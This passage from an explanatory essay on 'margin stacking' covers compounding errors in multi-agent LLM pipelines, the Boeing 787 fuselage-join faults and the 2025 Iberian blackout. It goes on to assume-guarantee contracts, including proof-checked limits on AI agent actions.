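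The simplest model of such a chain multiplies success rates, as in the example of the 200 certified agents. If each of m steps succeeds with probability a, the whole chain succeeds with probability aᵐ. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Six Sigma Agent*, a paper from the AI company Lyzr, that with 99% accuracy per step, the chance of completing every step correctly is 90.4% for ten steps but only 36.6% for a hundred.

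The calculation assumes that errors at different steps are independent. If errors shared causes, more tasks would again finish without an error. The calculation also assumes that every error is fatal and that no later step repairs one. If later steps corrected half of all errors, about 61% of hundred-step tasks would succeed instead of 37%, and if they corrected nine in ten, about 90% would.

Researchers also express compounding as an amplification factor, but they define it differently. A theorem in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) defines it as a team's failure rate divided by a single agent's. If a team of n agents fails whenever one of them does, the factor is at most n by the union bound. The paper also quotes measured factors of 17.2 for agents working independently and 4.4 for agents with a central coordinator. By the theorem's definition, a factor of 17.2 would need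 at least 18 agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) defines one amplification factor as a ratio of error rates and another by the extra computing work that failed coordination causes. The limit of n doesn't apply to the second.

### Mistakes that later stages fail to catch

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) follows wrong figures through a chain of four agents that write financial reports. A researcher agent extracts figures from company filings, an analyst agent calculates changes and ratios from them, a writer agent turns the results into prose, and a reviewer agent checks the text for consistency. Only the researcher sees the filings. Singh and Pawar inserted 346 errors into the researcher's output for 140 questions, changing amounts by 15–40% and percentages by 3–12 points.

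The errors became harder to find as they moved down the chain. GPT-4o, acting as an auditor without access to the correct figures, flagged 72.0% of them in the first agent's output and 50.9% in the last agent's. A program that compared the text with the correct figures found 91.9% at the start and 67.1% at the end. Both methods missed the same 23.7% of the errors in the final reports, although all of these had been detectable at the start. Singh and Pawar attribute the decline to changes in the form of the errors. A checker can compare a cost of $71.2 billion directly with the filing, but has to redo a calculation to check a growth rate based on that cost, and may find nothing to compare in a sentence about difficult market conditions.

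In another experiment, an automatic check, or gate, followed each of the first three agents. The gates caught 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the errors, so the escape rates rose from 24.6% to 48.3% and then 89.3%. The last figure probably overstates how hard it was to catch errors at the third gate. The percentages appear to refer to all 346 errors, but only about a quarter of these were still in the text by the third gate, so it could have caught about a quarter at most. Measured against the errors still present at each gate, the escape rates are roughly 22%, 26% and 57%, which still rise, but mostly at the last gate.

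With all three gates, 16.2% of the errors reached the final report, compared with 60.7% without any checks and 58.4% with a single check at the end. The design put the end check at a disadvantage, because no agent came after it to correct the errors it found. Early checks also had drawbacks. In about a third of the cases the gates caught, the next agent removed the wrong figure but didn't put in the right one, and the reports scored lower for consistency.

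Multiplying the three escape rates predicts that 10.6% of the errors survive, but the measured rate was 16.2%. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to figures that agents had rounded or written in another format. The multiplication assumes that the gates miss errors independently, but they all used the same matching program, so a format that got an error past one gate could also get it past the next.

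The inserted errors were outright mistakes, but margin stacking could also occur in the same pipeline. Its gates accept any figure within 2% of the correct one. Suppose that a company's sales rose from $100 million to $103 million. If the researcher agent reports $98 million and $105 million, both figures pass, and the analyst agent correctly calculates a growth rate of 7.1% from them instead of 3%. Errors in the other direction could make the growth look like a decline of about 1%. The study didn't test errors below 5%, so how often this would happen is unknown.

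### Accuracy lost at interfaces

A chain of agents can lose accuracy even if every agent follows its instructions, because an agent may leave out something that a later one needs. *The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss by giving mathematics problems to a chain of several calls to the same model. In one version, each stage after the first saw only the previous stage's output, while in the other it also saw the original problem. Both versions used the same models, stages and instructions.

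The largest loss, 40.5 percentage points, occurred with Google's Gemma 3 12B on a set of 200 competition problems. The model solved 15.0% when each stage received only the previous message and 55.5% when the stages also received the problem. It solved 79.5% in a single call. In the main four-stage chain, the loss was clearly above zero for 17 of 20 models on the competition problems and for 16 of 20 on a set of word problems with large numbers.

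Bu and colleagues tested whether the extra text alone might explain the improvement. In the word problems, they replaced every word, or every word but one, with blanks and kept the length and layout. The three models they tested did no better than with no problem text, so they needed the content.

Much of the loss depended on what the first stage was told to list. In a three-stage chain, Gemma 3 lost 36.5 points when the first stage had to list the numerical quantities and the question, but only 7.0 points when it also had to list every relationship between the quantities. A list of quantities can be complete and correct and still omit that one is twice another. Repairs worked best after such an omission. In a chain where the second stage dropped information, showing the problem to the third stage recovered 23.5 points, while showing it to the second stage made the result 2.5 points worse.

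The models in the study have at most 24 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to the strongest systems. But a better model doesn't necessarily avoid the loss. The newer Gemma 4 12B solved 86.5% of the competition problems in a single call but still lost 37 points in the chain.

These results are closer to margin stacking than the inserted errors are, because the system can fail even when a stage follows its instructions exactly. They are still not strictly margin stacking, because the stages had no verified limits and a single bad instruction is enough to cause the loss, without any build-up of small permitted deviations. Measuring each stage more accurately would not help here either; the instructions about what to pass on have to change.

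### Agents that repair errors

The compounding model leaves out repair, but later agents correct some errors even without special checks. In the financial pipeline without gates, they corrected 26.6% of the inserted errors. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, counted corrections in a chain of three agents that answered 673 multiple-choice questions. A planner proposed an answer, an executor saw that answer and solved the question, and a critic reviewed the result.

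For every model that Barrak tried as executor or critic, repairs outnumbered new errors. The best executor, Claude Sonnet 4, turned a wrong answer into a right one on 10.0% of questions and did the reverse on 0.25%. The same model had the weakest balance when used as critic, repairing 3.0% and harming 1.9%. These rates are shares of all questions, so they understate how often an agent repairs an error it receives. As planner on a set of standardised exam questions, GPT-4o gave 213 wrong answers in 526 runs, but only about 84 of the final answers were wrong. In half of these runs, stronger models held the later roles.

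Barrak also reports that handing over answers in a structured format raised accuracy by as much as 36 points compared with a simpler chain. The largest gain came when Claude held all three roles on a set of programming questions. Repair can't explain most of that gain, because Claude as planner in the structured chains already answered about 96% of the questions correctly. The same model answered only 54% correctly when it worked alone with a simpler prompt, which suggests that the prompts or answer formats made much of the difference.

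Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, found that larger models corrected almost none of the errors made by earlier agents. They gave 5,760 invented loan applications to four agents acting as regulator, data scientist, risk manager and consumer advocate, and tried all 24 possible orders. A system's *interaction topology* is which agents see which others' output, and in what order. Small models corrected about 20% of earlier errors. Models with 70 billion parameters or more corrected fewer than 0.1% and agreed with one another more than 99.9% of the time. The larger models therefore had a sensitivity close to 1, since they passed on the first agent's error without enlarging or reducing it.

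The order of the agents also changed how many loans they approved, although their instructions stayed the same. The size of this effect is uncertain because the paper gives approval rates from 67% to over 95% for small models in one passage and a range of 59 percentage points in another. When the agents voted separately, order no longer mattered, but a small model acting as judge approved about 98% of applicants, including 95% of those with poor credit. The individual agents had no verified limits, so the experiment can't show whether permitted deviations add up.

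The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. An agent can rework Barrak's questions to check the answers, but the correct loan decisions came from the researchers' own scoring formula. An agent that can't establish the right answer has little reason to overrule a confident one. The finding also concerns particular models from 2024, so it only weakly supports the paper's broader claim that more capable models make such cascades worse. The maths and finance experiments suggest a simpler condition, that a later agent needs access to the original problem or source to repair an error.

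### Whether more agents make a system more reliable

Designers can also add agents that do the same task and let them vote. If five agents each err in 5% of cases and their errors are independent, a majority is wrong in about 0.1% of cases. If half of each agent's errors come from a cause that affects all five, the majority is wrong in at least 2.5% of cases. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report for organisations that use several agents, calls the shared weakness of similar models "monoculture collapse". It also warns of conformity, where agents reinforce one another's errors instead of judging independently.

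*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested voting in a system that looks up official hazard warnings for chemicals. One agent finds the right web page, a second captures it as images, and a third reads the warnings. The researchers replaced the third agent with three different models and kept each warning that a majority reported. They tested nine substances, ten times each.

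GPT-5-mini made no errors in 90 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash made 7 in 87, and the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B made 30 in 90. The vote corrected 36 of these 37 errors, failing only when a lost connection left two models and one of them missed a warning. Voting was much better than the weakest model but no better than GPT-5-mini alone. The study covered only nine substances, and the errors were concentrated in a few of them, so it can't reliably show whether the vote and the best model differ in accuracy. It also can't establish whether the models' errors are independent.

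Tunctürk and colleagues point out that copies of the last agent can't correct an error they all receive from the same upstream agent. They didn't measure this, because they gave all three models saved copies of the correct pages, but it follows from the design of the system. Suppose the page-finding agent picks the wrong page in 2% of cases, and each reading agent independently errs in 5%. With one reader, the system fails in 6.9% of cases. Using three readers and a majority vote that adds no errors of its own reduces this to 2.7%, but adding more readers can't bring it below 2%.

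The same figures can produce margin stacking in the strict sense. If the maximum allowed failure rate is 2% for the page finder, 5% for each reader and 2.5% for the whole system, the version with three readers exceeds the system limit even though every agent has passed verification and is within its own limit.

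## Two physical failures tested against the definition

The example assumes that the page finder and its three readers stay within their limits. After a real failure, investigators usually find that some parts kept to their limits and others did not. Two well-documented cases, a faulty join in the fuselage of the Boeing 787 and the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, show where margin stacking applies and where it doesn't.

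### The rear fuselage of the Boeing 787

Boeing builds the 787's fuselage in sections, largely from carbon-fibre composite, and joins them end to end. Section 47, at the back of the cabin, holds cabin pressure, while section 48 behind it supports the tail. Cured composite is much stiffer than aluminium, so uneven surfaces don't flex enough to close the gaps between them. Workers fill these gaps with *shims*, thin pieces made to the thickness of each gap. Any remaining gap can concentrate stress where the load should pass smoothly between sections.

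Each mating surface had to be flat to within 0.005 inches, about the width of a human hair, over any 5-inch span. Each shim had to be thick enough to fill its gap. The system limit applied to the finished join, which had to carry *limit load*, the highest load the aircraft is expected to meet in service. Boeing's *787 Quality Information* describes tests in which engineers loaded a complete airframe to limit load and then to 150% of it.

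Some aircraft missed the flatness tolerance, and some had shims of the wrong size. Aviation Week's *New Boeing 787 Fix Details Reveal Extent Of Gap Check Challenge* explains that a laser system scanned the surfaces before assembly and that software used the scans to make the shims. In some cases the software wrongly capped the shim thickness at 0.061 inches. A shim of that thickness would have left 0.009 inches of a 0.070-inch gap unfilled.

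Boeing had built 980 of its 787 aircraft by August 2020, and several hundred had at least one of the faults, according to an industry source in Aviation Week's *New 787 Problems Spotlight Boeing's Quality Issues*. Boeing said that each fault alone was "not up to specifications" but that the aircraft still met limit load. Eight aircraft had both faults in the same place and no longer met limit load, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Identifies Production-Related Structural Issues In Multiple 787s*. Air Canada, United Airlines and Singapore Airlines took them out of service.

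Suppose a sound join can carry 150% of limit load and each fault lowers that by 30 percentage points. A join with one fault can then carry 120%, and a join with both can carry 90%. These losses are invented, and two faults in one place might weaken the join by more than the sum of their separate effects. But the example matches the pattern Boeing reported, in which either fault alone used up part of the margin and both together used up all of it.

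The parts that used up the margin did not meet their own specifications, so this isn't margin stacking in the strict sense. Boeing's component limits seem to have been adequate, since neither Boeing nor Aviation Week suggests that flat surfaces and full-sized shims would have made a weak join. Correcting either fault would also have made the eight aircraft able to carry limit load again. Boeing introduced corrected shim software in October 2020.

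The case comes closer to margin stacking if a manufacturer tolerates single faults. Boeing saw no need for immediate action on aircraft with only one of the two faults, because each aircraft still met limit load. Once engineers accept a fault on those grounds, it becomes the effective component limit. Meeting these wider limits no longer ensures that the join is strong enough, so someone has to check combinations of faults. Documents that Aviation Week obtained list 57 kinds of departure from Boeing's requirements across the aircraft. These form 1,596 possible pairs, although only faults that weaken the same structure can combine in this way.

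### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. The blackout affected more than 50 million people and lasted up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts, which published its final report in March 2026. The panel's briefing, *Expert Panel Final Report* (ENTSO-E, 2026), describes the event as the first European blackout caused by excessive voltage.

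Grid operators control voltage mainly through *reactive power*, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current network without doing useful work. Equipment can raise the voltage by supplying reactive power or lower it by absorbing some. Lightly loaded power lines also supply reactive power, so the voltage tends to rise when less electricity flows through them.

In the half hour before the blackout, power and voltage on the grid began to swing. Operators in Spain and France damped the swings by cutting exports and connecting more lines, both of which raised the voltage. At 12:32 the voltage on the main network, nominally 400 kV, was still below 420 kV. During the next minute, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped, disconnecting 355 MW of generation. Another 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz 19 seconds later, followed by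 928 MW more within the next two seconds.

These plants had been absorbing reactive power, so each loss raised the voltage and caused more plants to disconnect. By 12:33:24 Spain and Portugal had lost their last connection to the rest of Europe. Both countries' emergency systems had automatically cut off customers, but engineers had designed those systems for a shortage of power, and the drop in demand raised the voltage further.

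The system limit was therefore the voltage at which plants start to disconnect in large numbers, and the grid exceeded it because too little reactive power was absorbed.

### How little room the rules left

Most of Europe keeps its 400 kV networks between 380 and 420 kV. Spanish rules allowed up to 435 kV, at least occasionally, under a procedure that the trade publication Digital Substation dates to 1998. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they had entered service. The margin between the highest permitted operating voltage and the voltage above which generators could disconnect was therefore 0 or 5 kV. With the European limit of 420 kV, it would have been 15 or 20 kV.

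The disconnection near Granada illustrates how quickly a grid can use up 5 kV. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), the Spanish grid operator's report, puts the voltage at that substation below 418 kV before the event and at 424 kV afterwards. Suppose the network is at 430 kV, which the rules permit, and a similar loss raises it by 6 kV to 436 kV. Any plant with the lower requirement may then disconnect. Its loss raises the voltage again, and plants with the higher requirement may follow at 440 kV. A cascade could begin this way without any operator or plant owner breaking a voltage limit.

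Red Eléctrica objects to this reading of the rules. It points out that 435 and 440 kV are the least that plants must withstand, not the voltages at which they should disconnect, and that owners should normally set their protection more than 2% higher (almost 9 kV for a 435 kV threshold) and add a time delay. This is sensible engineering, but an owner who cares mainly about protecting expensive equipment has little reason to go beyond the minimum, so a guarantee for the whole grid can rely only on what the rules require of each plant.

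A blog post that reprints part of the panel's report, *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025* (2026), shows that the voltage in Spain exceeded 440 kV, 1.1 times its nominal value, for 16 seconds. Europe's scale for classifying grid incidents counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, so under that scale Spain had a complete blackout but no excessive voltage.

### Which parts kept to their limits

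| Part of the grid | What the rules required | Whether it complied |
|---|---|---|
| Main network before the disconnections | At most 435 kV | Yes, though it came close at about 10:30 |
| Renewable plants | Reactive power in a fixed ratio to output | Mostly; Red Eléctrica found breaches in about 22% of cases |
| Conventional plants | Requested reactive power at least 75% of the time | Several did not |
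| Protection at larger plants | Stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV | Many settings did not comply |
| Solar units below 1 MW | No duty to stay connected at high voltage | No such rule to break |

The fixed ratio for renewable plants comes from a royal decree of 2014. The plants behind the Granada transformer were producing 355 MW and absorbing 165 Mvar of reactive power. If they had halved their output at the same ratio, they would have absorbed only about 82 Mvar, however high the voltage was. A plant that obeyed the decree and reduced its output on schedule therefore made the voltage problem worse. The British energy research centre UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) notes that renewable plants can regulate voltage but that Spain didn't require them to. Red Eléctrica had proposed a new rule and was waiting for the regulator's approval.

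The requirement for conventional plants (gas, coal, nuclear and large hydroelectric) had a different gap. It covered each plant's own record, so it didn't prevent all the plants from lapsing at the same moment. If ten plants each supply the requested reactive power 75% of the time, and their lapses are independent, all ten supply it together only 5.6% of the time. According to ENTSO-E's briefing, the requirements also didn't specify how plants should respond to fast changes, and plants paid no financial penalty for falling short. Several plants did worse than even this rule allowed, although the panel notes that some may have had exemptions.

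Small solar units disconnected while the voltage on the main network was still acceptable. Inverters, which connect solar panels to the grid, respond to the local voltage, which can be too high even when the main network's is acceptable. Red Eléctrica attributes the high local voltage to transformers that had adjusted to the earlier low voltages and didn't readjust quickly enough when the voltage rose. It estimates that the grid had lost nearly 700 MW from small units by about 12:22. In the last minute before the Granada event, demand on local networks rose by another 317 MW. Modern Power Systems, reporting the panel's preliminary findings, says the rise could reflect lost rooftop solar, a real increase in demand, or both.

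Whether the larger plants complied depended partly on where the voltage was measured. The Granada transformer connects a 220 kV network, which collects power from several plants, to the 400 kV grid. Its protection disconnected it because of high voltage on the 220 kV side, while the 400 kV side was at 417.9 kV. Its owner could argue that the protection had responded to a real overvoltage, but Red Eléctrica calls the disconnection incorrect because the plants' duty to stay connected applies to the voltage where they join the main grid. Digital Substation reports that at least ten disconnections broke the applicable requirements. The panel could not establish a cause for many others in its preliminary report.

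### The dispute over responsibility

Red Eléctrica blames the power companies. It says the grid was within its limits, conventional plants failed to absorb the reactive power they were required to absorb, and several generators disconnected when they should have stayed on. One of its experts sat on the panel, but Red Eléctrica still denied any wrongdoing after the final report, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*.

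*The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025* (Rouco, 2026) presents the results of a study, commissioned by the power companies Endesa and Iberdrola, that blames the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, for scheduling too few conventional plants in southern and central Spain. Only 11 thermal units were running at 12:30, a number not seen on any other day that year. In a simulation of the grid at that moment, losing 1,268 MW of renewable generation made the voltage at one southern substation run out of control. The three largest disconnections in the government's account totaled 1,635 MW. With the plants that Red Eléctrica scheduled two days later, the margin would have been 2,758 MW instead of 1,268 MW.

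Rouco also calculates that the margin would have been 2,964 MW if Red Eléctrica had not switched lines and *shunt reactors*, devices that absorb reactive power, in the half hour before the blackout. But the operator was connecting lines to damp dangerous swings, so leaving them disconnected would have been risky too. It had disconnected reactors because the swings had temporarily lowered the voltage. Staff had to reconnect them manually, and at 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in use.

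The two accounts are compatible, because an operator can schedule too few plants and those plants can then absorb less reactive power than they should. Balkan Green Energy News reports that a Spanish government committee found fault on both sides. Red Eléctrica had scheduled ten units, but one became unavailable the day before and the operator didn't replace it in time. Several of the others responded inadequately, and some supplied reactive power instead of absorbing it. The commissioned study is useful evidence of how thin the margin was, but its simulation doesn't show whether each plant that disconnected had the right to do so.

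Spain's regulator, the CNMC, has not yet decided who broke the rules. Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026) reports that the CNMC expects to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and will leave Red Eléctrica's until last. Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026) reports that the first proposed fines are for minor infringements and can't exceed €600,000 each. El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reports that only three cases involve allegations of very serious breaches, including one against Red Eléctrica's parent company and one against Iberdrola.

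### A test for margin stacking

An event is margin stacking in the strict sense if it meets three conditions:

1. Every component was within its own limit.
2. The component limits did not protect the system limit, even if every component obeyed them.
3. There was no single component whose correction would count as fixing a fault.

The last condition is needed because a component can meet its specification and still be faulty if the specification is wrong. During its later inspections of the 787, Boeing found that it had based the fatigue analysis of the forward pressure bulkhead on incorrect thermal loads. A bulkhead could match its drawing exactly and still need inspection earlier than planned. Correcting that design repairs a fault in one part, whereas the vehicle's path planner had no such fault to repair, since it was already as fast as its developers had promised. A faster planner would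 get the braking command out on time, but only by giving one module a tighter limit than before.

| Case | All components within limits | System limit unprotected | No single fault to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two 60 kW generators on a 100 kW cable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Boeing 787 join | No | No | No |
| Iberian blackout | No | Yes | No |

Most large accidents will not meet this definition because investigators nearly always find a part that breached its specification. In those cases, we can still ask whether the system would have failed if each such part had been at the limit of its specification instead of beyond it. The 787 join would apparently have held under that condition.

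The answer for the blackout is less clear. The network was below 420 kV at 12:32, so it would have met even the stricter European limit, and the first big disconnection happened at a voltage that the plants should have withstood. This suggests breaches did much to start the cascade. But plants that followed the fixed-ratio rule were also pushing the voltage up, as were small solar units that weren't required to stay connected, and the rules left very little margin to stop a cascade once it had begun. The panel's simulations indicate that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the collapse, but they don't show whether full compliance alone would have.

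The panel's recommendations address both problems. The panel wants grid operators to check the protection settings at power plants, which would repair faults in individual components. It also wants Spain to adopt the 420 kV limit and wants renewable plants to regulate voltage wherever possible. The last two changes would be necessary even if every plant had obeyed the old rules.

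## What proofs about components establish about the whole

Spain's rules limited each power plant separately, and the grid might have exceeded its own limit even if every plant had obeyed them. Engineers can look for this kind of gap before they build a system. They give every component a *contract*, which sets out what the component may assume about its surroundings and what it must guarantee in return, and then try to prove from the contracts alone that the system is safe. If the proof succeeds, the system stays within its limit even when every component is at its own limit. This doesn't conflict with a 2026 theorem that safety doesn't carry over from components to the systems they form, because the theorem applies to a different kind of component check.

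### Contracts and how they combine

*Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) brought several older theories of contracts into one framework. It is mainly for industries such as car making, where different suppliers develop parts of one system at the same time. *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 2023) states the definitions compactly.

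The definitions start from *behaviours*. A behaviour is one complete course of events, such as the times and errors of all five of the vehicle's modules for one image. An *assume-guarantee contract* is a pair of sets of behaviours, (A, G). A contains the behaviours in which the surroundings do what the component relies on, and G contains those in which the component does its job. If M is the set of behaviours that a component can display, the component meets the contract when

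M ∩ A ⊆ G

A component meets its contract if every one of its behaviours that satisfies the assumption A also satisfies the guarantee G. If the assumption fails, the component can do anything without breaking its contract. Theorists usually make this explicit by adding to G every behaviour outside A, which doesn't change which components meet the contract.

If no surroundings can satisfy a contract's assumption, every component meets the contract, so verifying a component against it proves nothing. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) therefore check that some surroundings can satisfy each contract's assumption and that some component can meet the contract.

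For two contracts in this fuller form, (A₁, G₁) and (A₂, G₂), the composition rule gives a contract for the pair:

G = G₁ ∩ G₂

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂)

Here ¬ means everything outside a set. The pair meets both components' guarantees. The pair's assumption can be weaker than the two original assumptions together, because one component may supply what the other relies on. *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (2008) explains that the formula accepts a course of events if it satisfies both assumptions or if the components' guarantees already rule it out. The rule extends to any number of components. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) describes the result as the strongest contract that a system satisfies when each component meets its own contract.

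To prove a system safe in this way, engineers have to show three things:

1. Each component meets its own contract.
2. Each component's assumption follows from its neighbours' guarantees and from what the engineers know about the outside world.
3. The combined guarantees imply the property that the system must have.

The vehicle's five modules pass the first two steps because each has a proven limit of 120 ms and assumes nothing about the others' times. The third step correctly fails because their limits add up to 600 ms, which exceeds the vehicle's 500 ms limit. Contracts therefore expose margin stacking at the design stage if someone has specified the 500 ms limit as the property to prove.

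The rule also covers components that rely on each other. Suppose the detector uses the tracker's output to decide where to look, and each guarantees accuracy only if the other is accurate. Both can then be inaccurate without breaking either contract. The formula excludes this case from the combined assumption, so the pair guarantees accuracy only if something else prevents both from being inaccurate at once.

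Engineers can also work backwards from the system's limit to find the limit for one component. Incer and colleagues define the *quotient* of two contracts as the loosest contract for a missing component that will make the finished system meet its specification. If four of the vehicle's modules may each take 120 ms, they can use 480 ms of the 500 ms limit. A fifth module that can't read the elapsed time may then use only 20 ms, a quarter of its normal time. If it can read the elapsed time, it may use whatever the other four left.

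Shared quantities are harder to handle than ordinary connections because they don't pass from one component to the next. Benveniste and colleagues devote a separate theory to scheduling software tasks, which they call subtle because time and computing resources have "a strong global flavor". They apply the theory to Autosar, a software standard for cars. Developers using Autosar first design functions as if each had a virtual computer, and later give the tasks time budgets. Benveniste and colleagues also observe that development split between companies often fails because specifications leave out how a part will be used, including possible interference through shared resources.

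### Where the margin sits in a proof

Suppose the vehicle's detector guarantees a position error of at most 0.3 m. The planner assumes an error of at most 0.5 m, and under that assumption it guarantees at least 1.6 m of clearance when passing a cyclist. The law requires 1.5 m. This design has a margin of 0.2 m between the detector's guarantee and the planner's assumption, and another 0.1 m between the planner's guarantee and the legal requirement.

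| Error the detector guarantees | Error the planner assumes | Gap | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 0.30 m | At most 0.50 m | 0.20 m | Succeeds |
| At most 0.50 m | At most 0.50 m | 0 | Succeeds |
| At most 0.51 m | At most 0.50 m | −0.01 m | Fails |

An implication either holds or doesn't, so the proof succeeds whether the gap is 20 cm or zero. If the detector's developers learn that they have 20 cm to spare, they can switch to a cheaper camera that guarantees only 0.5 m. Margin can also be lost unnoticed when the contract stays the same. Incer and colleagues note that composition respects refinement, which means engineers can replace a component with any other that meets the same contract, or a stricter one, without redoing the system proof. The new component may work much closer to its limit than the old one did.

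The planner keeps its distance for every error up to 0.5 m, so the system is safe even with both modules at their limits. A gap of zero is therefore not margin stacking. The danger is that a premise could be false. If fog pushes the detector's error to 0.51 m, the planner's assumption fails and its contract no longer guarantees any distance. The vehicle would probably still pass the cyclist safely, but the proof can't establish that.

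*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes *robust contracts* as a remedy. If a component's surroundings violate its assumption by no more than a small tolerance ε, its guarantee weakens at most in proportion to the violation. A planner that loses no more than a centimetre of clearance per centimetre of error would still guarantee 1.59 m in the fog. Robust contracts require a measure of how far a behaviour is from the permitted ones. Distances and times have obvious measures, but Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a suitable one for the plans that language models write, where a small change of wording can alter the meaning completely.

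### Guarantees that hold with some probability

Few AI components allow a proof that covers every case. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, built a tool that combines proofs with test results and with assumptions, such as a manufacturer's specification for a sensor. Each piece of evidence gives a lower bound, p, on the probability that a contract holds, and a confidence, c, that the bound is correct. For two contracts, the tool combines them as follows:

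probability that both hold ≥ p₁ + p₂ − 1

confidence = c₁ × c₂

The probability formula is the union bound, so it doesn't require failures to be independent. If ten components each meet their contracts with a probability of at least 99%, at 99.9% confidence, the lower bound for the whole system is 90%, at 99% confidence.

Multiplying the confidences assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, which may not be true if two teams use the same test cases. This matters little when confidence is high, since the union bound also gives 99.0% for the ten components without that assumption.

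Vin and colleagues tried the tool on a simulated emergency braking system with three distance sensors. The radar is reliable if the car ahead is wide enough, the laser is reliable if there is no rain or snow, and the camera has no guarantee. The system uses the median of the three readings. If the radar and the laser are both accurate to within some error, the median is accurate to within the same error, whatever the camera reports. The researchers proved this. The proof covered 35% of the simulated situations, and they spent all their testing on the other 65%.

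Eight hours of simulation showed, with 99.8% confidence, that the vehicle kept its distance in at least 94.59% of situations when the analysis used the sensor guarantees, compared with 91.55% when it didn't. With the guarantees, 15 minutes of testing gave a better bound than eight hours without them. In a second study, of a drone flying along a wall in wind, the bound rose from 99.61% to 99.81%.

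These gains come from using proofs for the easy conditions and tests for the hard ones. In the drone study, the researchers tested the hard conditions by simulating the whole drone, so these joint checks would include any tendency of the sensors to fail together in strong wind. The bounds are still modest, since a guarantee of 94.59% allows the braking system to fail in about one situation in 18. One percentage point of this shortfall comes from the brakes, which the researchers assumed would perform as specified in at least 99% of cases. The guarantees also apply only to the simulation, and the researchers leave its differences from real roads to future work.

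The braking contracts show how one component can account for another component's worst permitted error. The controller must brake fully as soon as the measured distance falls to a buffer plus the largest error that the sensors' contract allows. Because the error and the buffer appear in the same inequality, the perception team can't use up the controller's margin without changing the controller's contract.

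Bensalem and colleagues apply probabilistic contracts to agents that run on language models. In their example, a caregiver tells a robot to visit three rooms, check on the residents and bring water to any who need it. A *user layer* compares the robot's plan with the instructions and the house rules. An *operational layer* then checks that the robot is certified for the current conditions and blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. While the robot moves, a *functional layer* limits its speed and force. Each layer's guarantee serves as the next layer's assumption, so the gap between guarantee and assumption is zero by design.

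If each layer works with a probability of 99%, the union bound guarantees 97% for all three. The chain rule of probability gives the exact value:

P(safe) = P(U) × P(O, given U) × P(F, given U and O)

where U, O and F stand for the three layers meeting their guarantees. If the user layer succeeds in 99% of cases, and each later layer succeeds in 99.5% of the cases in which the earlier ones did, the robot is safe in 98.0% of cases.

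Bensalem and colleagues also give a bound that adds the probability of each pair of layers failing together back to the 97%. This bound is wrong if all three layers can fail at once. If the layers fail in 1% of cases, always together, the formula gives a guaranteed safety of 100% when the true figure is 99%. This matters because several layers may rely on the same language model, and a single fault in it could disable them all.

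The paper is a proposal without experiments, and its authors say the probabilities would be hard to estimate. Each step of an agent's work depends on the previous ones, so standard statistical methods don't apply directly. Developers would also have to repeat the estimates whenever they changed the underlying model. The architecture covers only one agent, and the authors regard extending it to several as the most important next step for the architecture itself.

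### A budget shared by two payment providers

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system that enforces limits on an AI agent while it works. To pay, book or send something, the agent must supply a proof that the action respects its contract. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is valid. The guarantee doesn't depend on the agent's honesty or competence, because the agent can't find a valid proof for an action that breaks the contract. The authors have checked the framework's theorems by computer.

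In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip for at most €2,000, including fees. After the agent has booked a hotel for €900, it can prove that a booking for €1,000 stays within the budget, but not one for €1,200. Nobody needs to divide the €2,000 among hotels or payments in advance, since every proof refers to the running total. The Airlock thus checks each action together with the earlier ones before it happens.

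Suppose that the agent can pay through two providers. Let a₁ and a₂ be the amounts that the providers actually charge, and b₁ and b₂ the most that they could charge according to the Airlock's records. With a total budget of B, the proof needs three inequalities:

a₁ ≤ b₁

a₂ ≤ b₂

b₁ + b₂ ≤ B

Adding the first two lines gives a₁ + a₂ ≤ b₁ + b₂, and the last line then gives a₁ + a₂ ≤ B. If the bounds are €1,200 and €700, for example, the charges together can't exceed €1,900.

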